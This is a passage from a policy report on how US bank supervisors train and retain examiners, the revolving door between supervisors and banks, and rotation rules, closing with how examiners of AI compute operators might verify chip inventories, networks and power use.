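The OCC recruits mainly from business and finance courses. Applicants need a bachelor's degree in a field such as accounting, economics or finance, three years of relevant work, or a mix of both. Certified public accountants also qualify. Applicants take up to three multiple-choice tests on a computer, and a low score on any of them ends the session. Those who pass have a 30-minute interview with standard questions, and the best candidates attend a "Career Exploration Week" that includes a final interview.

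New examiners spend six to eight months on a training team that takes part in real examinations and meets bank managers. They then work alongside experienced examiners, mostly at community banks but sometimes at larger ones. Small banks are useful for training because one visit can cover lending, capital, interest rates and compliance, whereas a trainee at a very large bank might spend weeks on a single loan portfolio.

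An OCC examiner may travel for 15 to 95 percent of the year, depending on the office and the banks assigned to it.

After several years, trainees can take the Uniform Commission Examination. Those who pass receive a commission from the Comptroller and can lead examinations of national banks and federal savings associations. The OCC's pay timetable puts this in year 6. A 2026 OCC notice describes one executive post responsible for both the training programs and the examination. That executive has to produce enough examiners and keep the standard high, which may be difficult when the agency is short of people.

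The FDIC's path is shorter. Trainees complete courses, work on examinations, meet a series of benchmarks, and pass a Technical Examination. Some of the agency's examiners teach other examiners at its Corporate University. *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2024), a yearly report by the FDIC Office of Inspector General, put the time from hiring to commission at about four years. The 2026 edition gave a training period of three years.

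The FDIC has separate divisions for examining banks' financial safety and their treatment of consumers, so its examiners have a narrower focus, which may partly explain why their training takes less time than the OCC's. Shorter training costs less and gets examiners into lead roles sooner, but it gives them fewer examinations to learn from. Many of the most important problems, such as a bank nearing failure, are uncommon in good years.

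The Federal Reserve's path has the same main parts. Each Reserve Bank recruits its own trainees, who take courses, work on examinations under supervision and pass tests before receiving a commission. This also normally takes several years.

### How technology specialists train

Technology specialists at the OCC usually follow the same path as other examiners. The agency says examiners specialize over time, and it offers seven fields, including bank information technology, capital markets and money laundering. An information technology examiner is in the same job series and pay band as other commissioned examiners, according to the OCC's *NBE/BE (LB Field Examiner) with emphasis in BIT*, a job notice for a post at large banks.

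The post in that notice is at "Step 2" of band V, a level the OCC reserves for more complex work. Moving to Step 2 adds 6 percent to base pay. For an examiner with a base salary of $96,000, roughly the minimum at commission, that comes to about $5,800 a year. Technology staff who run the OCC's own systems are in bands III to V unless they become managers. They would have to become senior examiners to earn band VI pay without managing people.

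This system teaches technology to accountants better than it attracts engineers. The OCC's list of suitable degrees includes marketing but not computer science, although the agency accepts other closely related fields. An experienced engineer might also be reluctant to spend years learning to examine loans before leading a review of computer systems.

The FDIC gives some examiners extra training and classes them as subject-matter experts, with intermediate and advanced levels in technology. Its inspector general reported in 2024 that 31 percent of the advanced technology experts could have retired in 2023, a share that would rise to 62 percent in 2024 and 69 percent in 2026. Such large jumps suggest a very small group. The percentages would fit a group of 13 people, with four, then eight, then nine eligible to retire.

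A later audit gave somewhat different figures, with 53 percent of the advanced experts eligible in 2024 and 63 percent in 2028, according to PYMNTS's *Inspector General Report Points to Banks' Cybersecurity Risks*. The FDIC conducted 1,205 technology examinations in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Examiner Shortage Looms Amid Changing Risk Landscape*. If the group of advanced experts is as small as it seems, less-trained examiners must have done most of those examinations.

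The FDIC Office of Inspector General found that staffing problems also affected the agency's ability to examine banks' outside service providers on time. Some of these companies run computer systems for many banks at once, so examining them is probably the closest that bank supervisors come to examining a compute operator. The FDIC has thousands of employees, so its trouble doing these examinations on schedule is discouraging.

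### Who leaves, and when

The best data on examiners who leave come from the FDIC's inspector general. They cover the years before the large staff cuts of 2025.

| Year | Share of examiners who left | Resignations |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 4% | 38 |
| 2021 | about 6% | 83 |
| 2022 | about 7% | 85 |
| 2023 | 6% | 100 |

These rates are not alarming for a large employer. But resignations kept rising in 2023, and the overall rate fell because fewer people retired. Between January 2018 and January 2023, the FDIC's main supervision division lost nearly 200 more people than it hired, about 9 percent of its staff, and the division that examines banks' treatment of consumers lost about 14 percent. During the same period, the FDIC decided that both divisions needed more people than before.

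The overall rate also obscures a serious turnover problem among trainees. Examiners with two years of training had a turnover rate of 15.4 percent, compared with 4.3 percent for other FDIC employees with two years of service. The difference suggests that something about the job drives examiners away, or that other employers want them more than they want other FDIC staff. Frequent travel could be part of the reason, and two years of training could already be enough to impress a bank.

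Many FDIC trainees left well before earning their commissions, so the usual worry that banks hire examiners away once they are commissioned covers only part of the problem. Bonuses for commissioned examiners would come too late to keep these trainees.

Retirement is a larger risk among senior staff. In 2023, 30 percent of the FDIC's supervisory examiners were eligible to retire, and the inspector general expected that share to reach 53 percent in 2027. The share of other examiners eligible to retire was expected to rise from 15 to 29 percent. The FDIC has found that many people work past the date when they could retire. But trainees learn from experienced colleagues on real examinations, so each senior examiner who leaves also reduces the agency's ability to train new ones.

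Losing experienced examiners can affect examinations even when every post is filled. The temporary staff the FDIC sent to Signature Bank often lacked experience with large banks, and the inspector general listed examiners' skills among the reasons the agency's findings were late.

The FDIC's workforce shrank by a fifth in 2025, and 797 of those who stayed, or 17 percent, were eligible to retire in 2026. Banking Dive reported in 2025 that the head of the main supervision division and the directors of the Atlanta, Dallas and New York offices would all retire within the year. The FDIC told its inspector general that its planned number of examiners would still be enough to conduct every full examination the law requires.

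The agency also withdrew more than 200 job offers to examiners early in 2025 (FDIC Office of Inspector General, 2025). Most of the effect will come later. If 200 recruits had started in 2025 and 5 to 15 percent had quit in each of three years of training, the FDIC would have had about 120 to 170 more commissioned examiners in 2028.

In a 2026 survey, 35 percent of bank leaders thought their latest examiner was inexperienced compared with those of earlier years, according to Bank Director's *Banks Start Fresh Amid Regulatory Turnover*. Among banks supervised by the FDIC, the figure was 42 percent. Some bankers may call an examiner inexperienced because they disliked the findings, but the higher figure for FDIC banks is what one would expect given the agency's staff losses.

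The FDIC has known about the problem for years but has not organized a good response. In February 2021, it drew up a plan for replacing key staff. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Succession Management and Employee Retention Efforts* (2025) found that the effort still had no executive in charge, too few resources and no central set of data. The agency was still developing a system to analyze why people leave. Other agencies share the problem, and the GAO has listed the management of federal staff as a high-risk area since 2001.

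### How many trainees an agency needs

Suppose an agency wants to keep 100 commissioned examiners. It has to replace those who leave each year, and it must hire extra trainees because some will quit before they finish:

recruits per year = (N × q) / (1 − r)^T

Here *N* is the number of commissioned examiners, *q* is the share who leave each year, *r* is the share of trainees who quit each year, and *T* is the number of years of training. If an agency has 100 commissioned examiners and 7 percent leave each year, it needs seven new ones a year. If training takes four years and 15 percent of trainees quit each year, about 52 percent of recruits finish, so the agency must hire about 13 people a year to produce seven examiners.

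The next table shows how the numbers change with the length of training and the trainees' quit rate. In every case, 7 percent of the commissioned examiners leave each year. The last column shows the total number of people in training just after a new group arrives.

| Years of training | Trainees who quit each year | Recruits per year | People in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 8.2 | 23 |
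| 3 | 15% | 11.4 | 29 |
| 4 | 5% | 8.6 | 32 |
| 4 | 15% | 13.4 | 43 |
| 6 | 5% | 9.5 | 50 |
| 6 | 15% | 18.6 | 77 |

The length of training matters most when many trainees quit, because more of them leave with each extra year. With a six-year course and a 15 percent annual quit rate, the agency would need 77 trainees to maintain a staff of 100 commissioned examiners, who would have to teach them while doing their own work. If commissioned examiners left at 14 percent a year instead of 7, the figures in the last two columns would double.

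The 15 percent rate is pessimistic. It comes from FDIC examiners with two years of training, and those close to a commission and the raise it brings may be less likely to quit. But the example is optimistic in assuming that everyone who stays passes the test.

### Who pays for the training and who benefits

Bank Director's *FDIC Staffing Shortages Could Impact Banks* puts the cost of training an examiner in the FDIC's older four-year program at about $400,000, or $100,000 a year if spread evenly. In the example with a four-year course and a 15 percent quit rate, the 43 trainees would cost about $4.3 million a year and yield seven commissioned examiners, at about $610,000 each.

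Reducing the quit rate to 5 percent would lower the cost to about $3.2 million a year, or $455,000 per new examiner. The agency could therefore pay each trainee up to about $34,000 a year more and still break even, if the raise reduced quitting that much. It might not, because someone who resigns over constant travel may not stay for a higher salary. The agency would also be paying more to trainees who never intended to leave.

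A bank that hires a commissioned examiner from the FDIC gets the benefit of the examiner's training without paying for it. If the bank offers $20,000 a year more than the FDIC pays, the extra salary would take 20 years to equal the $400,000 the FDIC spent on that training.

Economists call training "general" when many employers can use it and "specific" when only one can. An employer that provides general training usually tries to recover the cost by paying trainees less than they could earn elsewhere. The training for a commission is partly general and partly specific. The legal power to lead an examination is worthless once an examiner resigns, but a bank will pay for someone who can analyze loans and predict what examiners will object to. About a quarter of departing FDIC employees said in exit surveys that they were leaving for jobs at banks or elsewhere in the private sector.

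An agency could require trainees to stay for a few years after their commission or repay part of the cost of their training. That would protect the agency's spending but might put off good applicants, especially those with other offers. The agency could also raise pay earlier in the course, when the FDIC's trainees seem most likely to leave. The OCC's timetable puts most of the increase at the end, which gives trainees a reason to finish but relatively little reason to stay through the early years.

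### Paying examiners for results

Higher salaries might keep examiners at an agency without making them more willing to confront a bank. *Paying Bank Examiners for Performance* (Tung and Henderson, 2012), published by the Cato Institute, proposes a bonus plan meant to change that. Tung and Henderson, both law professors, argue that examiners in the 2008 crisis usually saw the problems but had little reason to force banks to correct them. Examiners spent more than 100,000 hours at Washington Mutual in the three years before it collapsed.

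Tung and Henderson think that most people in an examiner's position would choose to write a good report without demanding changes from the bank. They explain this by what an examiner can gain or lose, and do not allege bad faith. An examiner is plainly at fault for a late or careless report, but rarely takes the blame for a bank failure, because it has many possible causes. Demanding changes means arguing with the bank and with one's own superiors, and does not raise the examiner's fixed salary. Examiners may also hope to work for a bank one day.

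Under the proposal, examiners would regularly receive "phantom" securities, which are promises of cash tied to the market value of the bank's debt and shares. Examiners would not own the securities, so they could not trade them on inside information. Each award would pay out after three to five years. The payment would depend on the bank's performance relative to other banks, so examiners would not gain from a general boom or lose from a general slump.

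Most of the award would follow the bank's debt, because shareholders and lenders have different interests. If a risky strategy succeeds, shareholders get most of the gain. If it fails, lenders bear much of the loss. Consider an invented award of $20,000, with $16,000 linked to debt and $4,000 to shares. The bank takes a gamble that raises its share price by 10 percent and lowers the value of its debt by 5 percent:

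0.10 × $4,000 − 0.05 × $16,000 = $400 − $800 = −$400

The examiner loses $400 and so has a reason to object. If the award were split equally, the examiner would gain $500 from the same gamble. The proposal still includes some shares in the award so that examiners do not try to stop all risk-taking, including sensible lending.

A separate bonus would apply when a bank is close to failure. Examiners tend to wait too long, hoping the bank will recover, and the delay usually increases the cost to the deposit insurance fund. The bonus would be larger if the fund's losses were small. Nobody can observe what the losses would have been if the examiner had acted at another time, so Tung and Henderson suggest estimating them from past failures, and perhaps penalizing an examiner who closed a bank that could have survived.

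Tung and Henderson answer two main objections. One is that bonuses might weaken examiners' sense of public service or attract people who care mainly about money. Experiments have found such effects, and they accept the risk. But they point out that agencies already pay bonuses. The FDIC gave them to 2,000 examiners in 2006, without tying them to any market measure. They also think that public spirit alone did not work well enough before 2008.

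The other objection is that a bank's managers and the economy affect its share price much more than an examiner does. Tung and Henderson reply that this matters little at a well-run bank, where the examiner has little to do. At a bank taking dangerous risks, the value of its debt should fall, which gives the examiner a reason to act. This reply depends on investors noticing the danger. If they miss it, the examiner's award will show no sign of trouble until shortly before the bank fails, when a warning is least useful.

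The proposal also has practical problems. Most of the OCC's banks are small, and few small banks have publicly traded debt. Privately held banks, where examiners seem to add the most information, have no share price on which to base a reward. The OCC also requires new employees to sell their bank securities, according to the USAJOBS notice. Phantom securities would avoid the legal problem of ownership but restore the financial interest that the rule is meant to remove. An examiner close to a payout might hesitate to make a finding that would force the bank to report a loss.

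The bonus might also go to the wrong person. At Washington Mutual, the examiners' superiors failed to force a correction, so paying the examiners more for good results would have done little unless the agency's leaders had the same incentive. But leaders oversee many banks, so their bonuses would depend even less on how they handled any single one.

Tung and Henderson also assumed that examiners were hard to dismiss, and saw some value in this because it protected them from political pressure. That protection is now weaker in some senior posts. A 2026 USAJOBS notice, apparently for a post at the OCC, describes the job as "at-will" and says the holder cannot appeal a dismissal to the board that normally hears such cases. An examiner who can be dismissed for displeasing the agency's leaders already has a strong personal incentive, but it does not necessarily favor strict supervision.

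No American bank supervisor appears to have tried the proposal, so there is no direct evidence on whether it would work. It would suit a compute supervisor even less, because a customer's misuse of rented chips might not lower the value of the operator's securities.

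## Movement of staff between supervisors and industry

The revolving door is the movement of staff, in either direction, between a supervisor and the firms it supervises. Examiners who hope to work for a bank one day may be lenient with it, whatever their agency pays them. Supervisors also hire people from the industry, who may bring useful knowledge and old loyalties. Critics fear that the revolving door leads to capture, in which a supervisor comes to serve those firms instead of the public.

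### Four claims about the revolving door

Arguments about the revolving door often run together four claims that predict different things.

| Claim | Direction of movement | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners go easy on banks to win jobs there | Supervisor to industry | Lenient examiners get the jobs, and fewer people leave when enforcement is strict |
| Examiners favor complex rules because banks will pay for people who understand them | Supervisor to industry | More people leave when enforcement is strict, and rules become more complicated |
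| Recruits from industry bring skill | Industry to supervisor | They find more problems than their colleagues do, at any firm |
| Recruits from industry bring sympathy for it | Industry to supervisor | They find fewer problems, especially at firms they have ties to |

More than one of these claims can be true. An examiner who used to work in banking might find problems at most banks faster than other examiners do, but still miss them at a former employer. The claims also call for different remedies, because banning examiners from leaving to work for banks doesn't address the sympathies of an examiner who has just come from one.

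Economists usually call supervisors' leniency in return for a job "quid pro quo" and supervisors' incentive to favor complex rules "regulatory schooling". Some also use "schooling" for the more innocent idea that banks hire former supervisors for their knowledge. Evidence that banks hire for this reason counts against quid pro quo, but it does not show that anyone made the rules more complicated.

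### Departures in booms and during strict enforcement

General surveys of American workers include too few examiners for researchers to study their careers, and the main monthly survey picks up only about two a year. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, therefore collected career histories from a professional networking website. They found 34,064 people who had worked for the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC, the Office of Thrift Supervision or a state banking department over about 25 years. For comparison, they also collected the histories of people who had worked at the same private firms but never for a supervisor.

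Supervisors lost more people to the private sector in booms and hired more in bad times. They also gained more staff, on balance, in states where banks were less profitable, had more bad loans or failed more often. Moves between supervisors and private firms were less than half as common as job changes within the private sector.

The researchers then compared these moves with each agency's severe enforcement actions, such as cease-and-desist orders, by state and year. Both hiring and departures rose when enforcement was intense, though departures rose less. Departures should have fallen if examiners won jobs by being lenient, so Lucca and colleagues concluded that the results were inconsistent with quid pro quo and consistent with regulatory schooling. The earlier study of rotating state and federal examiners similarly found that state supervisors lost more staff to the private sector when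 they gave harsher ratings.

However, the test compares agencies and years, not individual examiners. An agency could issue many orders in the same year that one of its examiners went easy on a bank and got a job there. Banks under orders also need people who know how to satisfy a supervisor, so they may hire more examiners in strict years regardless of how those examiners had behaved. Lucca and colleagues call their evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent" and say it cannot rule out distortions on a smaller scale. They also did not measure how complex the rules were, so their support for the schooling claim is indirect. In *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Liberty Street Economics, 2015), they warned against treating the findings as conclusive.

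The evidence is clearer that supervisors struggle to keep staff. Better-educated staff stayed for less time because more of them left for private firms. About 88 percent of staff who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later. If staff left at a constant rate, about 4 percent of the remaining staff in the earlier group and 14 percent in the later one would have left each year.

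Some of this change may come from incomplete career histories, since someone who spent a year at the FDIC in 1988 might no longer list it. In addition, about 60 percent of the profiles came from the Federal Reserve, which employs many people who do not supervise banks. But the later figure is close to the 15.4 percent turnover among FDIC examiners with two years of training, so the problem is probably real.

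### Staff who keep their options open

*Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) studies federal employees while they are still in their jobs. Studies of people who have already left cannot easily show how the hope of leaving affected their work. For one year after they leave, federal law bars employees whose pay reached a threshold ($172,400 in 2021) from contacting their former agency to influence its business. Someone who wants to stay attractive to private employers therefore has a reason to keep their pay just below the threshold.

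The researchers compared the number of people at each salary with the number expected if the threshold had no effect. In 33 agencies, including the FDIC and the SEC, unusually many people earned just under the threshold. By their estimate, 49 percent of staff in these agencies responded to it, giving up an average of $6,400 in pay. People who stayed below it had earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues earlier in their careers, then accepted fewer promotions as they approached it. The SEC was exempt from the rule until 2013, and its staff began to cluster below the threshold only in 2014.

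This is strong evidence that some officials protect their chances of a private job, but weaker evidence that they treat firms leniently as a result. Agencies with this clustering imposed fewer rules and less paperwork than others, but they also differed in their powers and in the industries they oversaw. The SEC provides better evidence on leniency. After the restriction began to apply there, enforcement activity rose among lawyers paid above the threshold, whose outside job options had just become less valuable.

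The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier draft, *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), found clustering in 13 agencies instead of 33 and estimated that 32 percent of their staff responded. The method also depends on people paid near the threshold, most of whom are senior. A newly commissioned OCC examiner earns well below it, even in New York, so the results are more informative about managers than about the examiners who read loan files.

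Research on other agencies is mixed. The draft's literature review cites a study in which patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, which is close to a direct observation of quid pro quo. It also cites a study in which aggressive SEC trial lawyers were more likely to get private-sector jobs. A law firm may value a lawyer who wins cases, while a company seeking a patent benefits directly from a generous examiner. A bank could want either a lenient examiner or a strict one, depending on whether it needs a favor or better controls.

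In *Navigating the Revolving Door*, Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2025) traced the careers of senior federal regulators and found that those who had moved between the public and private sectors enforced more strictly and managed more complex regulations than those who had not. This seems to contradict the evidence of leniency, but these officials are a different group from those who hold down their pay to keep a future move open. Experience in industry could make officials more effective even if the hope of returning makes some of them cautious.

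### Banks that hire former supervisors

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied American financial firms between 2001 and 2015 and found little evidence of fewer enforcement actions or lower fines in the two years before and after a firm hired a former supervisor. Less enforcement around the time of a hire would be expected if firms hired former supervisors to reward leniency or to get favors from the supervisors' old agency.

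When a firm announced that it had hired a former regulator as an executive, its share price rose that day by an average of 0.6 percent relative to its industry. The gain was 0.8 percent when the former regulator joined the board or became one of the three most senior executives. Other changes among the top three executives brought no such gain on average.

The firms also became safer. In the quarter after a hire, firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5 percent of its average level. Firms borrowed less relative to their assets, and some cut dividends. Firms that employed former regulators were also more likely to have an executive in charge of risk and a board risk committee. The effects were mostly stronger when recruits came from the FDIC, the Federal Reserve or the OCC, which monitor firms' risk-taking, than when they came from agencies that mainly police markets.

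Shive and Forster conclude that firms often hire former supervisors when they see a need to reduce risk, perhaps because the agency has asked them to. The hire would then partly reflect a decision the firm had already made. The decline in risk did not appear when a firm hired from an agency that did not regulate it, which suggests that knowledge of the firm's own supervisor mattered.

This study's main weakness is that it counts only public enforcement. Bank supervisors do much of their work through confidential ratings and matters requiring attention, where a favor would be easier to hide than in a published fine. The researchers accept this limit and conclude only that any exchange of favors is "not flagrant".

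Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2016), in *Regulatory Connections and Public Subsidies*, are more critical of ties between banks and supervisors. They studied 448 listed American bank holding companies from 2001 to 2013 and found that 157 had at least one director connected to a regulator. They asked whether these companies could take more risk at the public's expense.

Their method treats deposit insurance as a subsidy whose value depends on how likely the bank is to fail. A bank that takes more risk without adding capital makes the insurance more valuable to its shareholders, because the public bears more of the possible loss. The study estimates two relationships:

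change in debt ratio = α₀ + α₁ × (change in asset risk)

change in insurance value = β₀ + β₁ × (change in asset risk)

The debt ratio is the bank's debt divided by the market value of its assets, and the insurance value is the fair price of insuring each dollar of that debt. If supervisors and creditors do their job, a riskier bank has to reduce its debt, so *α₁* is negative. But it may not reduce its debt by enough to offset the added risk. The bank gains no extra subsidy from taking more risk only if *β₁* is zero or less.

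For the same increase in risk, connected banks added less capital than unconnected ones, so their shareholders gained a larger subsidy. In a hypothetical example, two banks with $10 billion of debt each become riskier and then add capital. The fair price of insuring $1,000 of debt ends up at $1.10 for the unconnected bank and $1.30 for the connected one. The connected bank's extra subsidy is 20 cents per $1,000, or $2 million a year.

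Lim and colleagues tested two explanations for the difference and rejected both. If banks and supervisors were exchanging favors, they expected the difference to be larger in more corrupt states, but it was not. If inside knowledge of supervision explained the difference, a connection to the Federal Reserve should have helped any bank, because the same rules apply under every agency, but it helped only banks that the Federal Reserve supervised. The researchers suggest that supervisors are unconsciously lenient toward banks with ties to their agency.

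That explanation is plausible, but it rests mostly on ruling out the alternatives. Corruption in a state's government may also be a poor indicator of how federal examiners there behave. Only 14 percent of the connections came from former employment at a regulator, and the rest came from public service roles, such as a seat on an advisory council or on the board of a regional Reserve Bank, like the one held by Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive. The study is therefore better evidence about bankers who advise supervisors than about examiners who leave for jobs at banks.

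### Recruits from industry

Supervisors who hire from the industry gain knowledge that might take years to teach. Someone who has run a trading desk, for example, knows where losses can go unnoticed. But any sympathy these hires have for the industry could cancel out this benefit.

Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2026), in *The Reverse Revolving Door in the Supervision of European Banks*, studied 185 executives who served on the boards of 13 national supervisors in Europe between 2002 and 2019. Almost 40 percent had worked in finance, and about a quarter had been managers there. Hiring varied widely between countries. Former bank managers made up about half of the executives with management experience in Spain and Sweden, while Italy's central bank promoted almost all of its board from within.

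The researchers first looked at how bank shares reacted to 123 announcements of appointments. On average, the shares barely moved, whether or not the new executive came from finance. The exception was 19 appointments in which the executive had once worked for a bank the authority supervised. That bank's shares rose by about 0.5 percent on the day and 0.8 percent over two days, but the gain disappeared within a week. Shares in competing banks fell slightly.

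If investors had expected the new executive to be a more skilled supervisor, there would be little reason for one bank to gain and its competitors to lose. Colonnello and colleagues therefore think that investors expected some favoritism. But share prices don't show whether supervisors actually favored any bank, and 19 appointments is a small sample. Over longer periods, the researchers found no consistent link between the share of executives from finance and how much capital banks held or how fast they grew, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

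By 2019, 41 of these executives with a finance background had left their boards, and 23 of them took private-sector jobs, all in finance. Six went to banks, and only one returned to a former employer. The same person can therefore bring old loyalties into an agency and hope for a future job in the industry, which makes the two influences hard to separate.

*Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024) comes closer to the everyday work of an examiner by studying SEC staff who review companies' financial statements. Many of these reviewers had worked for one of the Big Four accounting firms, which audit most large companies. The study used 14 years of employment records for more than 250 staff accountants to compare reviews of companies audited by a reviewer's old firm with other reviews.

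SEC review teams without a connected reviewer flagged errors 32 percent of the time, compared with 16 to 19 percent for teams with one, according to McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*. Connected reviewers also asked fewer questions and pressed companies less often to amend their accounts.

The effect was strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the SEC and then weakened. This pattern fits sympathy better than job-seeking, because a reviewer's hope of returning to an accounting firm would not obviously fade on that schedule. However, some who most wanted to return may have left by then. Toynbee suspects that the leniency is unconscious. A survey of Dutch regulators, cited by Lim and colleagues, supports that view. It found that people who had worked in finance identified more with the industry and did worse on some regulatory tasks as a result.

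The SEC results are a stronger argument for controlling which files a recruit handles than against hiring from industry. These reviewers may have done excellent work on companies that their old firms did not audit, and the SEC might have struggled to find enough accountants without them.

### Employment bans and recusal

Federal law bars some senior examiners from taking a job with a bank they recently examined. At the FDIC, the ban applies to people who led the examination of a bank on a continuing basis for at least two of their last twelve months at the agency. For one year after leaving, they may not work for that bank or its holding company.

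The ban covers very few people. The GAO reported in 2020 that the ban applied to only four people who left the FDIC between January 2017 and June 2019. The FDIC examines small banks only periodically, so it does not consider the people who lead those examinations to have continuing responsibility for the banks. An examiner could finish reviewing a small bank in June and join it in July. Even an examiner of a large bank could leave immediately to work for one of that bank's competitors.

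Other restrictions limit what former employees may do in a new job. Former FDIC employees may never lobby the agency about a specific matter, such as an enforcement case, that they worked on personally. For two years after leaving, they also may not lobby it about specific matters that were pending under their authority in their last year there. These rules protect the agency from lobbying by former colleagues, but they do not stop a bank from rewarding an examiner with a job.

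Recusal means stepping aside from work in which one has a personal interest. FDIC examiners must withdraw from an examination if they start looking for a job at the bank being examined. Recruits from a supervised bank may not work on matters involving it for their first year, and no one may work on matters involving a bank that employs a family member. These rules do little to hinder recruitment because they leave people free to change jobs. They mainly complicate scheduling, since the agency needs someone else to do the work.

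Recusal does not cover an examiner who approaches the bank about a job after the examination ends. The FDIC's policy is to review the examiner's work if the bank hires them within 18 months, but the GAO found in 2020 that the agency did not systematically ask departing examiners where they were going. According to the GAO, the FDIC began asking in a 2021 pilot and made the practice permanent in 2022. The OCC already asked its departing staff, but GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) found that the OCC had no policy of checking for conflicts of interest when choosing an examination team.

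The SEC study suggests that a one-year recusal is too short for recruits. In their first year, reviewers had a 3 percent chance of being assigned a company audited by their former firm. By the second year, the chance was 25 percent, even though the effect on their work lasted several more years. A longer recusal would be practical at the SEC because reviewers could work on companies audited by other firms. It would be much harder at a supervisor that oversees only a few firms.

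Employment bans harm recruitment more because they make the training a supervisor provides less valuable to its staff. Kalmenovitz and colleagues used a model to estimate the effects of several policies across the federal government.

| Policy | Change in leniency | Change in the supply of recruits |
|---|---|---|
| End the one-year restriction on contact | +1.7% | +0.2% |
| Extend the restriction to two years | −0.5% | −0.13% |
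| Double the chance of catching and reprimanding lenient officials | −50% | −4.1% |

By these estimates, supervisors would lose about one recruit in 770 under a second year of restrictions, and leniency would fall by only 0.5 percent, partly because people can avoid the restrictions by keeping their pay below the threshold. With better detection, supervisors would lose about one recruit in 24, but leniency would fall by half, about three times as much per recruit lost as under a second year of restrictions. The exact figures deserve little confidence, since the earlier draft of the same study estimated that a second year would reduce leniency by 2.7 percent. But the comparison supports reviewing examiners' work over simply lengthening bans.

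The model covers limits on contacting a former agency. A ban on taking a job at all would probably deter more people, and would matter most to specialists whose skills only a few companies need. Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2025), in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, found a similar pattern among politicians. After states restricted what legislators could do on leaving office, fewer new candidates ran for state legislatures and incumbents became less likely to leave. Supervisors struggle to keep experienced staff, so they might welcome the second effect, but examiners may respond differently from politicians.

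Lucca and colleagues also warned that tighter limits on moving to or from the private sector could make it harder to hire and keep talented people unless agencies changed other incentives. An agency could raise pay to make up for these limits, but it would then have less money to hire more examiners.

### Rotation and the FDIC's case managers

Rotation moves examiners to a different bank after a set time to keep them from becoming too close to a bank's managers. It doesn't restrict where they can work later, so it should deter fewer applicants than an employment ban, though some may dislike extra travel or having to move. An FDIC examiner can lead the examination of a large bank for up to five years and must then stay away from that bank for at least two. At small banks, the same examiner may lead no more than two examinations in a row.

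These limits do not apply to the FDIC's case managers, who work mainly from regional offices. A case manager is the main point of contact for a large bank, reviews the examiners' draft report and can propose changes to the ratings. In November 2024, the GAO reported that case managers for large banks could stay with the same bank indefinitely. The Federal Reserve and the OCC required people in similar roles to rotate every five years.

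The GAO's concern came partly from interviews with examiners. At two of the four FDIC-supervised banks it selected, examiners said that managers had substantially changed or deleted findings without their input. One examiner in charge learned of deletions only when they saw the final report as it went to the bank. Examiners at two banks also described biased behavior by case managers, including informal meetings with banks that may have been inappropriate.

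The FDIC objected that some findings seemed to rest only on interviews with individual examiners. The GAO had promised the examiners anonymity because some feared retaliation, so the FDIC could not respond to each account. The interviews also covered only a few banks, and examiners might resent a manager who overruled them for good reason. The interviews are evidence that a problem exists, but not of how common it is.

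The FDIC also rejected the recommendation on rotation. It argued that case managers are a safeguard because they provide a second opinion on examiners who may have become too close to a bank. Case managers rarely visit banks, and the Federal Reserve and the OCC have no identical position. The GAO replied that a reviewer with so much influence could also be captured. It accepted that rotating every case manager would be burdensome, and limited its recommendation to those responsible for the largest and most complex banks.

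By June 2026, the FDIC had introduced procedures requiring managers to consult the examination team before making substantive changes to findings at these banks, but the recommendation on rotation was still open, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). The new procedures should make it harder for a manager to remove a finding quietly. They offer less protection if a case manager's long relationship with a bank affects which problems the team looks for.

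The FDIC's reluctance is understandable because knowledge is lost when examiners rotate. An examiner who has spent years at a large bank knows which of its reports are unreliable and which promises it has broken. A successor can read the files but still needs time to learn this, and the bank's managers will know more about past examinations than the new examiner does.

An example shows how large the benefit of rotation must be to justify this loss. Suppose that a new lead examiner finds half the problems that an experienced one would in the first year at a bank, and all of them after that. Over ten years, one examiner would find 95 percent of the problems if familiarity did not weaken the examiner's judgment, while two examiners serving five years each would find 90 percent. Rotation would therefore be worthwhile if an examiner who stayed on would miss more than a tenth of the problems in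 years six to ten.

No study here measures how much examiners miss after five years at the same bank. At the SEC, teams with a connected reviewer flagged errors 40 to 50 percent less often than other teams, a much larger reduction than the one-tenth needed in the example. But those reviewers' ties were to a former employer and weakened over time, whereas an examiner's ties to a bank would grow. The comparison shows only that personal ties can affect findings enough to make rotation worthwhile.

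An agency can reduce the loss of knowledge from rotation by changing the lead examiner and the case manager in different years, so that one of them always knows the bank. It can also keep specialists on the team for longer than the person who decides the ratings. Both methods require enough experienced people to fill the gaps, and rotation also requires other suitable firms for examiners to move to. A supervisor with only three or four large firms would soon have to send examiners back to firms they had already examined.

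## What an examiner of compute operators would have to check

Examiners of compute operators would have to find out which chips an operator has, what ran on them and who the customers were. Much of this work requires skills that bank examiners lack. No agency appears to have done such an examination, so the tests below come from bank examination, ordinary auditing and research on verifying AI agreements.

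An operator trying to hide a job could falsify any one record, but falsifying several consistently would be harder. Examiners would therefore compare records that different people keep for different purposes, such as the scheduler's log, invoices and electricity meter readings.

### Chips, networks and power

An operator's inventory lists each chip's serial number and the rack that holds it. An examiner would pick some serial numbers from the list and look for those chips in the building, which would catch chips that the operator has sold or moved. The examiner would then pick some chips in the building and look for them on the list, which would catch chips the operator has left off. Auditors test warehouse stock the same way. An operator with several sites could still move chips between them before each visit, so examiners would also want the manufacturer's delivery records and, occasionally,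 a count at every site on the same day.

The network determines how many of those chips can work on one task. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, and slow links hold up the whole job. An examiner would read the network diagrams and switch settings, then measure some connection speeds, because diagrams go out of date. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests grouping chips into small pods whose outside links are too slow for a large training run. Examiners could then check the links instead of every job, though an operator might add faster cables between visits.

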